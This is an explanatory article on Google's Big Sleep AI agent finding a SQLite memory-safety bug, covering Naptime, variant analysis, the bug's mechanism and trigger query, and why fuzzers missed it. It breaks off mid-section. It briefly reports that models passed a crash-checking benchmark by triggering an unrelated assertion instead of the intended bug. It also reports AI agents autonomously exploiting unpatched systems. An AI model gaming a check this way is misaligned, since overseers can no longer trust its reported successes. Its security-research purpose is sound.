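# Sergei Glazunov and the Big Sleep team on variant analysis and why fuzzing missed a SQLite bug

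## The SQLite bug and who reported it

SQLite is an open-source database engine, a library of about 156,000 lines of C that other programs include to store and query data. In October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory-safety bug in a development version of SQLite. A one-line query could make SQLite write outside the memory it had reserved. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown security holes in widely used software. The agent is a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, that can run tools such as a code browser and a debugger and choose its next step from the results. The find drew attention in large part because SQLite's developers and Google had both tested SQLite automatically for years.

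The bug report credits Sergei Glazunov, a Project Zero researcher. Glazunov's public role is smaller than that credit might suggest, and it takes some work to tell which ideas about the bug are Glazunov's own.

In June 2024, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero described a framework called Naptime, which later became Big Sleep (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). They had worked on it since mid-2023, mostly to automate variant analysis, which uses a known bug or its fix to find similar bugs that remain. They hoped that language models would close some blind spots of automated testing and find bugs they called "unfuzzable". Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score on one set of benchmark problems from 0.05 to 0.71, but they wrote that, in Project Zero's opinion, such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to a researcher's daily work.

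The Big Sleep team published its account of the SQLite bug on the Google Project Zero blog on 1 November 2024. The post is signed collectively and lists sixteen contributors alphabetically, including Glazunov and Brand, but not their individual roles. The argument that language models suit variant analysis, the explanation of why fuzzing missed the bug and the claim to be first all come from this post, so they are the team's views. Glazunov presumably shares them, but nobody outside the team can tell which sentences Glazunov wrote.

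*SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (Glazunov, 2024) is the bug report, a short technical document with a code listing, a query that triggers the crash and an estimate of the severity. Oddly, it doesn't mention Big Sleep, so someone who read only the report would assume a person had found the bug.

### Fuzzing in brief

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Purely random inputs rarely get far, especially in a database engine, where the parser immediately rejects most of them because they aren't valid SQL (the language of database queries).

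A coverage-guided fuzzer does better by tracking which parts of the program each input runs. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further small changes to it. The best-known example is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michal Zalewski wrote in 2014. SQLite's developers write that fuzzing was not an effective way to find bugs before AFL. Since 2016 Google has also run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. It automatically downloads SQLite's latest code changes and emails the developers when something breaks.

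A fuzzer's corpus is the collection of example inputs it starts from and adds to. The SQLite developers' own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, starts with 336 input files. A harness is the small program and build settings that connect a fuzzer to the code under test, and the fuzzer can't reach any code the harness leaves out. SQLite's build instructions for one AFL harness include a text-search extension and a spatial-index extension, disable the loading of any others, and enable the program's internal checks.

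A tester also needs an oracle, a way to tell that something went wrong. The oracle can be a crash, a failed internal check, or a report from a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer. AddressSanitizer adds tests around memory accesses when the program is compiled and halts the program at the first bad access. Most fuzzers look only for errors like these, which are easy to detect. SQLite's developers single out Manuel Rigger as an exception because Rigger's fuzzers also catch cases where SQLite computes a wrong answer. Glazunov and Brand built Naptime around the same sort of oracle as ordinary fuzzers. When the agent reports success, a separate controller checks that the program crashed.

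### How the bug works

The bug is in an extension called generate_series, which behaves like a table of whole numbers. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` gives ten rows, from 1 to 10. The table has one visible column, "value". SQLite's *series.html* also lists three hidden columns, "start", "stop" and "step", and a row identifier, the number SQLite uses to refer to a row.

Before running a query on this table, SQLite plans it by calling a function named seriesBestIndex with a list of the query's conditions, such as "stop = 10". Each entry includes the number of the column it applies to. SQLite numbers real columns from 0 and uses −1 for the row identifier, which is not a real column. All code that reads the column number has to handle that special case.

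seriesBestIndex did not allow for it. The function keeps an array of seven slots, aIdx, in which it notes where in the list each kind of condition appeared. It deals with conditions on "value" (column 0) early on and separately. For everything else it subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as the slot number:

| Condition on | Column number | After subtracting 1 | Where the function writes |
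| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 1 | 0 | first slot |
| stop | 2 | 1 | second slot |
| step | 3 | 2 | third slot |
| row identifier | −1 | −2 | two slots before the array begins |

C does not automatically check array positions, so slot −2 means the memory two slots below the start of the array. The array is on the stack, where a running function keeps its local variables, so the bug is called a "stack buffer underflow". Glazunov's report gives a short query, `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1, 1) WHERE rowid = 1`.

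The AddressSanitizer output that Glazunov included agrees with this reading of the code. It places the array at bytes 32 to 60 of the function's stack frame, which is 28 bytes, or seven 4-byte slots. Slot −2 should then begin at offset 32 + 4 × (−2) = 24, and the tool recorded a 4-byte write there, 8 bytes before the start of the array.

How much harm the write does depends on what is stored there. In the team's tests, a release build kept a pointer just below the array, and the stray write replaced the pointer's lower 32 bits. The pointer holds the address of the condition that the function is examining, so the function would follow the damaged address on its next pass through the loop. Both the post and the report call this "likely exploitable", but warn that exploitability varies with the compiler and build settings. The AddressSanitizer output confirms the bad write but not the overwritten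 pointer, which only the team's own observation supports, because the array is the only object listed in the frame. Neither document includes a working exploit.

### The check that release builds leave out

In seriesBestIndex, an assertion right after the subtraction checks that the slot number is between 0 and 2, which is the rule the bug breaks. In a build with debug assertions on, the program stops there with an error message before it can write anything. Big Sleep used such a build, so the agent saw a failed assertion, and its final summary describes only that. The memory corruption appears in builds without the assertion.

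SQLite's developers compile assertions, including this one, out of the release builds that people use, partly because leaving them in makes SQLite run about three times slower. In their code, an assertion means they have a proof that the condition always holds, and they reject using assertions as a safety net. When they believe a condition holds but cannot prove it, they use a different kind of check, followed by simple code that handles the case where they are wrong. That kind of check on this line would probably have made the bug harmless.

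The assertion was true in version 3.46.1, where the function in SQLite's *series.c* skipped every condition whose column number was below 1, including conditions on "value" and the row identifier. The later development version skipped only "value", because new code in the function used conditions on that column. Conditions on the row identifier therefore reached the subtraction, and the assertion below it, which had not changed, was no longer true.

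### Timeline and reach

Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, dated that rewrite to 22 August 2024 when explaining a different fault in it on the SQLite forum (2025). Glazunov's report names a development build of 5 October. According to SC Media's *Google's Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite*, Google reported the bug on 9 October and the developers fixed it the same day. The date fits the report, which sets a 90-day disclosure deadline of 7 January 2025. Version 3.47.0, the first official release with the rewritten function, followed on 21 October, as SQLite's release notes (2024) record, so the faulty code never reached an official release. (The report gives the affected version as "3.47.0", but that is the label the development build already carried.)

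SQLite as a whole had been fuzzed for years, but the faulty lines were less than seven weeks old, which affects how one reads the headline.

The bug would have had limited reach even if it had shipped. Glazunov notes in the report that the generate_series extension is on by default only in SQLite's command-line shell, where a person types queries by hand, and not in the library that other software embeds. An application would have been exposed only if its developers had added the extension and an attacker could get a suitable query into it. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and discloses vulnerabilities, called the work "impressive" in IT Brew's *Google's 'Big Sleep' AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) but considered this "a relatively simple bug" to find.

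### The claim to be first

In the Google Project Zero post, the team wrote that it believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a new "exploitable memory-safety issue" in widely used software. People objected almost at once, and the team itself had cited the most awkward counterexample.

Team Atlanta's automated system, Atlantis, found a bug in SQLite during the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers had planted bugs in real programs for entrants to find, but this one was already in SQLite. Atlantis combines language models with conventional program analysis. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* traces the bug to the text-search extension, where the code reads the value of an option without checking that the user supplied one. The code then reads one place past the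 end of the list, treats the zero stored there as an address and crashes. The organisers posted the crash to the SQLite forum on 6 August 2024, in AIxCC Reporting (2024), *Crash in FTS5 Module*, and the fix was released in version 3.46.1.

This was a previously unknown memory-safety bug in the same program, so the claim to be first, ahead of Team Atlanta, depends on the word "exploitable". Brand defended the distinction on the team's behalf in a statement to IT Brew, saying that a crash of this type is "not usually something attackers can exploit to take control of a system". A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued that a bug that lets someone crash a program is exploitable, because the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities counts loss of availability as itself a harm. Under a stricter definition, the commenter added, neither bug qualifies, because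 both require the attacker to supply SQL, which attackers normally cannot do. Another commenter replied that SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts query text through a badly written application, is still common.

The reply seems right about hostile SQL, and SQLite's developers evidently take the threat seriously, since they run dbsqlfuzz partly to harden the engine against it. Security researchers also commonly distinguish, as Brand does, between stopping a program and taking it over. But that distinction is a weak basis for claiming a "first", because Team Atlanta's bug was in the main text-search code and the Big Sleep bug was in an extension that the library leaves out.

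Alfredo Ortega's objection is harder to answer this way. On 17 August 2024, more than two months before the Big Sleep post, Ortega (2024) told a public security mailing list about a heap overflow in the kernel of the OpenBSD operating system, found with the language model Mistral-Medium "almost 6 months ago". A heap overflow is a write past the end of a block of memory, so it belongs to the same broad family as the SQLite bug. Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, a repost of an Infosecurity Magazine article, puts the discovery in April and its publication in June. These dates do not quite match Ortega's post, but they also fall well before October. The team might reply that Ortega's program, which Ortega calls a "simple tool", was not an agent, or that nobody had shown the overflow to be exploitable. Ortega called the team's claim "an honest mistake" by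 people who had not searched outside their own circle.

Ortega also pointed to a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library, that Google's open-source security team had found that autumn. In *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), published three weeks after the Big Sleep post, Google's OSS-Fuzz team more cautiously called the bug "one of the first" that language models had discovered in critical software. The models had written and improved the code that connects a fuzzer to its target, and the fuzzer then found the bug.

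## The case for starting a language model from an earlier bug

The Big Sleep team gave its agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems, a narrower task than finding any bug in SQLite. The first reason for this choice was what attackers do after a patch comes out.

### Attackers keep returning to patched bugs

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 41 zero-days were detected in use in 2022. Of these, 17 (just over 40%) were variants of vulnerabilities that were already public, up from 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of earlier zero-days.

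The cause is often a patch that blocks one way to reach a bug without fixing the bug itself. Stone (2022), then at Project Zero, describes an iPhone flaw that developers had patched by checking whether a size was too large, but not whether it was too small. In another case, developers fixed a bug in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016. Attackers were using the bug in 2022.

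In the Google Project Zero post, the Big Sleep team concluded from this pattern that fuzzing is not catching such variants and that searching for them by hand must be worth attackers' time. The team then argued that language models suit this kind of search. Starting a model from a fixed bug, rather than asking it to find any bug in a large program, provides a specific theory to test: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

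The argument is strongest when the same mistake recurs in code that looks different. A model that reads the source might recognise the repeated mistake, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer only tracks which code has run. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, called the focus on variants "really clever" in The Record's *Google uses large language model to discover real-world vulnerability*, partly because human security research tends to cluster in the same way.

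But the 40% figure is based on a 2022 total of 41 zero-days. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) raised that total to 62 after Google merged the records of two of its teams. If none of the 21 additions was a variant, the share drops to 27%. The rise since 2020 is also hard to interpret, because Google listed better detection of variants by defenders as one possible cause. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days for 2025 but didn't report what share were variants, so it doesn't show whether the pattern has lasted.

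A bigger problem is that a list of zero-days can't show that fuzzing is especially bad at finding variants. Bugs that fuzzers catch in time never become zero-days, so the list contains only bugs, variants or not, that fuzzing missed or wasn't used to find. One entry does fit the team's argument closely. In 2022, attackers used a Firefox bug that was a variant of a fuzzing crash developers had fixed in 2021. Other entries fit badly, such as one of the Microsoft Exchange flaws, a request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. That kind of flaw doesn't normally cause a crash, so an agent that depends on crashes to confirm its finds would miss it too. For fixes that are later undone, such as the WebKit one, Stone recommends regression tests, which rerun the old failing case after every change and don't need a language model.

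### How Naptime works

Naptime imitates a human researcher who reads some code, makes a guess, tests it and revises it. Glazunov and Brand gave the agent four tools:

- A code browser shows the source of any function or variable the agent names, and lists the places that refer to it.
- A Python tool runs scripts in a sandbox, for calculations and for building inputs that have to be exact.
- A debugger runs the target program on an input, stops where the agent asks and evaluates expressions there. The program is a build with AddressSanitizer.
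- A reporter lets the agent declare success, which triggers the automatic check for a crash, or give up.

The automatic check matters because language models readily produce plausible accounts of bugs that don't exist. When the test is whether the program crashes, nobody has to judge the account first. But any crash passes the test. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many test programs in one benchmark set contained an assertion that failed on any character other than a letter or digit. Models could pass by triggering the assertion instead of the intended bug, so Glazunov and Brand removed it and reran the tests.

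They also run many independent trajectories, which are complete runs of the agent with its reasoning, tool calls and results. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one trajectory, but found this "highly inefficient". Starting over repeatedly and letting each run follow its own hypothesis worked better.

In their tests on the corrected benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that later found the SQLite bug, scored 0.22 with Naptime and 0.27 with a plain prompt and no tools when it had one attempt per problem. With twenty attempts, it scored 0.58 with Naptime and only 0.32 with the plain prompt. So on these problems the tools didn't help on a single try, and the gain came from repeated tries with a reliable check at the end.

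Glazunov and Brand acknowledged that such benchmarks are far from real work. A benchmark problem always contains a bug, and the input always arrives by a known route. In a real program, they wrote, much of the job is "finding the right places to look". A seed commit, the code change the agent starts from, is an attempt to narrow that search.

### The SQLite experiment

The Big Sleep team described its work on SQLite as its first extensive variant-analysis experiment on real software. It picked SQLite because Team Atlanta had just found a bug there. The team collected recent commits and removed the trivial and documentation-only ones by hand. For each remaining commit, it gave the agent the developers' message and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. It then asked the agent to review the current code for related issues that the developers might not have fixed.

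The argument is about starting from a known vulnerability, but the successful run started from a recent commit, a large change to SQLite's query planner, which decides how to carry out a query. The agent read the change as correcting how the planner looked up conditions shared between the branches of an OR, where the old code risked slow plans or wrong answers. If that reading is right, the "previous bug" was not a memory-safety bug.

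The agent began by guessing where that change might have gone wrong. It named two planner functions that handle virtual tables, which are tables whose rows come from code instead of stored data. After several steps of reading, it adapted a test that the developers had included with the commit and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed a module called tcl, which the team's build of SQLite did not include.

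The agent worked out from the error message that it needed a different virtual table. It searched the source for built-in ones and found several in the file for SQLite's command-line shell, including generate_series. It chose that one "as a starting point" and wrote a query that might trigger "incorrect constraint handling". The planner passed the query's conditions to seriesBestIndex, the function with the faulty subtraction, and SQLite crashed.

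The team published only highlights of the run, which leave out the query that first caused the crash. This is the step where it would be most useful to know whether the agent had a reason to put a condition on the row identifier or simply tried things. The team says the agent was "quite vague" at this stage about what it was trying to trigger.

After the crash, the explanation became precise. The agent identified the field that holds the column number, worked out which values would break the assertion, noted that the row identifier's column number is −1, and wrote a short query to match. The team judged its final summary almost ready to send to the developers.

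The order of events suggests that the agent relied heavily on the oracle. Before the crash, the agent had only a suspicion about roughly the right area, which no developer could have acted on. The failed assertion gave it a line number and a condition to explain, and explaining a known failure is much easier than predicting one. The missing module may also have helped. If tcl had been available, the agent might have tested its first idea on that table and never tried generate_series.

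### Whether the bug is a variant

The team acknowledged that the bug is "only loosely related" to the seed commit, but said this is common in manual variant analysis, since understanding one bug often leads a researcher to others. The team thought the model's trajectory read a little like a human researcher's, starting from one idea, picking up others on the way and ending with a slightly different bug.

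Whether that makes the find a variant depends on the definition. In Google's count of zero-days, nearly every variant is paired with a particular earlier vulnerability whose fix was incomplete or was later undone. The SQLite bug has no such predecessor. SQLite's developers introduced it in August 2024, when they rewrote seriesBestIndex, and it has nothing to do with OR branches. Stone's much broader definition of variant analysis covers both searching for the same pattern elsewhere and "more thoroughly auditing the component that contained the vulnerability". The search loosely qualifies under that definition, because the seed commit and the bug both concern how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables.

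The agent seems to have done variant analysis and found a bug that wasn't a variant. The result therefore suggests that pointing a model at a recently changed area of a program can lead it to a real bug, which is a weaker claim than the one the team started from. It is hardly evidence that past bugs predict similar ones. The weaker claim may be more useful in practice, and Big Sleep has since begun reviewing new commits to V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, every day.

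(The mistake itself, forgetting that a special negative value can turn up where code expects an ordinary number, is one that attackers do exploit. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on Chrome that relied on poor validation of a special value of −2. A search for that pattern across SQLite would have been variant analysis in the strict sense.)

Even the weaker claim is hard to assess, because the team gave so few numbers. It did not say how many commits it collected, how many trajectories it ran for each, how many found nothing or how many reported a crash that turned out not to matter. The benchmark results show why these counts matter, since one success in twenty runs would be much better evidence for the method than one in twenty thousand. The team also did not say whether the August rewrite was among the seeds. An agent that started from that commit would have been given the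 faulty lines, and it would be interesting to know whether any such agent missed them.

The team also ran no comparison without a seed. The obvious control would be to run the same agent on the same version of SQLite for the same number of trajectories, with either no commit or one chosen at random from years earlier. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the seed and how much from the tools, the repeated attempts or the model's training.

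The Big Sleep team remarked that the agent seemed to know SQLite better than they did, and that it often used generate_series immediately, without looking up which virtual tables existed. SQLite is among the most widely discussed programs in the world, and the model had probably seen its documentation, source and many example queries in training, though it can't have remembered the bug itself, which nobody had reported. In an obscure or private codebase, the agent would have to learn all this by reading. The method might still work there, but the SQLite result is weak evidence that it would. The team called its results "highly experimental".

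### A lead from threat intelligence

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite bug, this time starting from threat intelligence rather than a commit. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that Google's threat-intelligence group had supplied the information, and that the flaw was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

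The bug, CVE-2025-6965, concerns aggregate queries, which compute values such as sums and counts over many rows. Google's security researchers, quoted in a message on the Openwall mailing list (2025), explain that when such a query refers to more than 32,767 different columns, SQLite truncates the number it uses to keep track of them. That limit is the largest value a signed 16-bit integer can hold. SQLite's developers say the program might then read past the end of an array. They fixed the bug in version 3.50.2, released on 28 June 2025.

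This bug mattered more than the one from October 2024 because it was in SQLite's main code and in released versions, but sources differ on its severity. Google called it critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates it one step lower, as "Important", because an attacker needs to get complex queries into the engine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 9.8 out of 10 on an older version of the standard scale and 7.2 on the newer one.

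This case is not a good test of the variant-analysis argument. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code to see where the vulnerability was. Neither Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, nor Walker explained what the lead consisted of, but it evidently included the knowledge that a bug existed and that attackers wanted to use it, which is far more than a commit message gives. The case fits the general idea that a model does better with a narrow starting point, but it doesn't show that an earlier bug is a good starting point.

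Walker and Joyce also gave no trajectory and no details of the attackers' plans. The bug and its fix are public, but the claim that Big Sleep stopped an attack rests on Google's word.

### Attackers can start from patches too

The Big Sleep team hoped that this work would give defenders an "asymmetric advantage". The team reasoned that attackers cannot exploit a bug found before release, because it is fixed before any user has the faulty code. The bug of October 2024 is a clear example. Joyce gave a different reason, that defenders own and control the systems they protect. He wrote in the same article that Google had not yet seen an "agentic attack", but that such attacks were surely coming.

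In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, covers attackers' use of autonomous agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google's analysts had found an AI system that started from newly released patches and attacked computers that did not yet have them, with no person directing each step.

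Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and some AI-written exploits failed. Matthews also quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

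An attacker uses a patch much as Big Sleep does, starting from a code change and examining what it reveals. The attacker's task is easier because they know from a security patch that there was a bug and roughly where, whereas a defender doing variant analysis is looking for a bug that may not exist. For the bug to still be exploitable, the attacker only needs some users to be slow to update.

Users are often slow to install fixes, and not always through their own fault. In one case from Google's 2022 review, the chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in a graphics driver in October, attackers were exploiting the flaw by November, and the fix did not reach Android until the following April. SQLite has the same problem on a larger scale because it is a library inside other programs, and the maker of each program has to adopt a fix and pass it on to users.

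The overall figures for 2026 don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Markovic reports Google's finding that disclosures of vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled between January and August, and that there were 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The rise in disclosures could be good news if defenders are finding more bugs before attackers do. The jump in zero-day exploits looks worse, but it is a single month, and Google warned in its 2022 review that such counts can rise because detection has improved.

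The team's case that defenders gain an advantage is convincing for bugs caught before release, provided defenders look before attackers do, since attackers can also read an open-source project's new commits. The case is much weaker for software already in use, because attackers can learn where to look from each fix that Big Sleep prompts, and the outcome depends on how quickly people install it.

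## Why fuzzing did not find the bug

The query that triggers the SQLite bug fits on one line, but fuzzers had been feeding odd queries to SQLite for almost ten years without finding it. The Big Sleep team gave two explanations in the Google Project Zero post. The fuzzers in regular use could not reach the faulty code because of how they were configured. The bug was also hard to find by fuzzing, and even when the team ran AFL on the right program, it missed the bug.

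The configuration explanation is easy to check and almost certainly right, but the evidence for the difficulty explanation is one experiment, run with a fuzzer that SQLite's developers had stopped using routinely five years earlier.

### Harnesses that left out the faulty code

OSS-Fuzz builds its SQLite harness without generate_series, so it could have run for years without executing a single faulty line.

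SQLite's developers also have their own harness, fuzzershell, which they wrote in 2015 for use with AFL. It includes generate_series, but as a copy pasted from the extension's source file. The copy, in *fuzzershell.c*, has one case each for conditions on "start", "stop" and "step". A condition on the row identifier matches none of them, so the function harmlessly ignores it. The developers rewrote the real function in August 2024 but did not update the copy, so anyone fuzzing with fuzzershell after that was testing old code.

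One existing setup could have reached the bug. The AFL repository that SQLite's developers maintain has scripts for fuzzing the command-line shell, the same program that Big Sleep examined. The team wrote that this setup "appears not to be widely used", probably because the step-by-step instructions in SQLite's repository build fuzzershell instead, with the shell setup as a side script, and because the shell accepts commands that run other programs. The developers left those commands out of fuzzershell so that a fuzzer could not accidentally delete the user's files.

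### The AFL experiment

The team wanted to know whether the bug was "shallow", meaning that any properly configured fuzzer would have found it quickly. They followed SQLite's fuzzing instructions with the command-line shell as the target, and checked beforehand that the corpus contained "generate_series" and "rowid". They ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours and did not find the bug.

The team then made the task easier, for example by adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary, a list of terms that the fuzzer inserts whole instead of assembling them letter by letter. That did not solve the problem either. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if the corpus already contained a query very similar to the one that causes the crash.

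150 CPU-hours is not much fuzzing. SQLite's developers keep their own fuzzer running on about 16 cores, which do that much in under ten hours. Fuzzing is random, and the team reported only one run of this length. If AFL needed 100 CPU-hours on average to find the bug, with the same chance in every hour, a single run of 150 would still miss it about 22% of the time (e^−1.5). On 16 cores, 100 CPU-hours takes a little over six hours. So the experiment shows that AFL doesn't find the bug within minutes, but a 16-core machine might still have found it overnight.

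### Why coverage gives no guidance

The team said fuzzing missed the bug because code coverage is not "a reliable guide" to it. The post doesn't go into detail, but the source code supports this explanation.

AFL keeps inputs that take a new branch. The faulty version of SQLite's *series.c* loops over a query's conditions, handling one per pass. The table compares an ordinary condition, `step = 1`, with the one that triggers the bug, `rowid = 1`, in a build without assertions.

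| Point in the loop | `step = 1` | `rowid = 1` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a LIMIT or OFFSET? | no | no |
| Is the column "value"? | no | no |
| Slot number | 2 | −2 |
| Is the slot number 0? | no | no |
| Can SQLite use the condition? | yes | yes |
| Is it an equality? | yes | yes |
| Where the function writes | third slot | two slots before the array |

Every branch goes the same way. Only the slot number differs, and AFL doesn't record the values of variables.

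AFL detects when a loop runs a different number of times, but the query that triggers this bug runs the loop as many times as a harmless query does. SQLite turns the arguments of generate_series into equality conditions, so the harmless `generate_series(1,1,1)` produces three conditions and three passes through the loop. The query in the bug report, `generate_series(1, 1) WHERE rowid = 1`, also produces three of each. Up to the bad write, AFL can't distinguish the two queries by their passes through this loop.

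Turning assertions on adds one branch, which stops the program when the slot number is out of range. A fuzzer can register that branch only by crashing the program, and by then it has already found the bug.

Coverage gives AFL some help with the earlier steps. Conditions on "value" have their own branches in the rewritten function, so AFL would keep the first query it found that contained one. A query that only displays the row identifier runs a small separate function, so AFL would probably keep that too. But coverage gives no signal for the last step, moving the row identifier into an equality condition.

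In the fixed version of SQLite's *series.c*, the developers check for the row identifier explicitly. A fuzzer that tried a query with a condition on the row identifier would now reach a new branch and keep the query. Coverage therefore leads fuzzers towards special cases that programmers remembered to handle, and the earlier version had no check for this one.

Hand-written tests have the same weakness. SQLite's developers test the core library until every branch has gone both ways, though they exclude extensions from that measurement. A test of `step = 1` would have covered most of the branches in the table without revealing the bug. The developers acknowledge in SQLite's testing documentation that their strict coverage standard discourages defensive code, and that without such code a fuzzer is more likely to find a path that causes problems.

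### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation illustrates why a missing signal matters so much. The numbers are invented, except for the speed of 400 tests per second, which SQLite's developers give for one instance of their fuzzer.

Suppose a query in the corpus is 50 characters long and the dictionary has 200 entries. Each mutation writes one random entry at one random position. The chance of putting the right word in the right place is 1/50 × 1/200, or 1 in 10,000. If several words must be right at once, and the fuzzer keeps nothing until all of them are, the overall chance is the product of the individual chances.

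| Words that must be right at once | Average number of tries | Time on one core | Chance of success in 150 CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25 seconds | almost certain |
| 2 | 100 million | 69 hours | about 88% |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 79 years | about 0.02% |

If the fuzzer could instead keep each correct word it found, finding three words would take about 30,000 tries, or 75 seconds. Coverage normally lets a fuzzer do this.

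The first row fits the team's conclusion about a corpus with a very close example. A query ending in `WHERE value = 1` differs by one word from a query that causes the crash. The two words have the same number of letters, so a fuzzer could overwrite "value" with "rowid" in place.

On these figures AFL should have had a good chance of finding the bug, since it would probably have kept a query like that. But AFL divides its time among all the inputs in its corpus. If only one mutation in a thousand started from a suitable query, the 25 seconds would become about seven hours and the 69 hours about eight years. The odds also depend on whether "generate_series" and "rowid" appeared in the same corpus file, which the team did not say. Real fuzzers combine inputs and make several changes at once, so the true odds could be well above or below these.

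### Whether AFL has reached saturation

The Big Sleep team compared its result with one from 2015, when AFL was new. Zalewski (2015), in *several issues in SQLite (+ catching up on several other bugs)*, reported around 22 bugs that AFL had found in SQLite's query parser after about 30 minutes of setup. They included a stack buffer overflow, a use of uninitialised memory and an invalid attempt to free memory. Zalewski thought the other 19 were probably less interesting. The team suggested that, after years of fuzzing, AFL had reached a "natural saturation point" on SQLite.

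The two results are less comparable than they seem. Zalewski spent half an hour preparing the job, but the message doesn't include the running time, so that can't be compared with the 150 CPU-hours. Zalewski was also counting every bug AFL found in code that had barely been fuzzed, while the team was looking for one particular bug.

A bigger problem with saturation as an explanation is that fuzzers saturate on code they have run on for a long time, and the faulty lines were only weeks old. No widely used fuzzer had run on them. Saturation can explain why AFL no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, but it does little to explain why fuzzing missed this new one.

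OSS-Fuzz's record suggests that fuzzers still catch new mistakes in SQLite when they can reach them. SQLite's developers write that OSS-Fuzz no longer finds historical bugs but occasionally finds problems in new changes. According to SQLite's documentation (2019), it sometimes found them overnight, before the developers' own fuzzer had run. The generate_series bug was of a familiar type, since most of the bugs AFL had found in SQLite were assertions that were false in obscure circumstances.

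### Better fuzzers than AFL

The team admitted that AFL is not the best tool for a text format like SQL. SQLite's developers had already replaced it with better fuzzers, chiefly dbsqlfuzz, in version 3.29.0 (July 2019). Dbsqlfuzz is a target-specific fuzzer, which means it is designed for one kind of program and the structure of that program's inputs. It changes the query and the database file together, and has found faults that earlier fuzzers missed because they changed only one or the other.

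The source code of dbsqlfuzz is not public, so it is hard to establish whether the fuzzer could reach generate_series. The best clue is fuzzcheck, a public test program from SQLite (2015) that can rerun saved dbsqlfuzz inputs. Near the top of its source, fuzzcheck declares two extensions, vt02 and randomjson, but not generate_series. If dbsqlfuzz regularly produced queries on generate_series, fuzzcheck would probably support it.

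The volume of testing is another clue. At about 500 million cases a day, dbsqlfuzz would have run some 24 billion between the rewrite of 22 August and the fix on 9 October. A fuzzer designed for SQL seems unlikely to have missed a one-line query for that long if the extension had been available to it. Neither clue is conclusive, but dbsqlfuzz probably lacked the extension, as the OSS-Fuzz harness did.

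Google's Chromium browser project has its own fuzzers written specifically for SQLite. Chromium's *Fuzzing SQLite* explains how to reproduce the bugs they find, which can require converting an input from the fuzzer's structured format back into SQL. These fuzzers appear to test the SQLite library, which leaves out generate_series by default.

Fuzzers that know the structure of SQL can also miss bugs. *Exploring and Exploiting the SQLite* (Qian, 2020) describes seven vulnerabilities and three other bugs that Qian's team found in SQLite even though Google was already running many such fuzzers. The team audited the code by hand as well as fuzzing it, and worked out which parts were weakest and why Google's fuzzers had missed the flaws there. They then gave Google a fuzzer aimed at one of those parts, and it found six more vulnerabilities or bugs in its first week and three in its second.

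That history shows that a fuzzer aimed at the right part of SQLite can be extremely productive, but that a person first had to read the code and decide where to aim it. Similarly, a fuzzer that builds queries from a list of tables and columns would probably have hit the generate_series bug within minutes if someone had put generate_series and the row identifier on the list. The Big Sleep team conceded that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be "at least as effective" as its agent at finding vulnerabilities.

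Critics also wanted a comparison with static analysers, which look for errors in source code without running it and usually take much less computing time than fuzzing. The request is fair, and the team reported no such test. But an analyser might not have done well. SQLite's developers noted that a column number can be −1 in a comment beside the field's definition, which most analysers would not read, although a person or a language model can. An analyser that assumes assertions are true would also have ruled out an out-of-range slot number because of the assertion after the subtraction.

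### Harnesses written by language models

If the main problem was a missing harness, the obvious remedy is to write more harnesses. This is tedious because someone has to learn how to call each function correctly before a fuzzer can test it, but language models turned out to be good at it.

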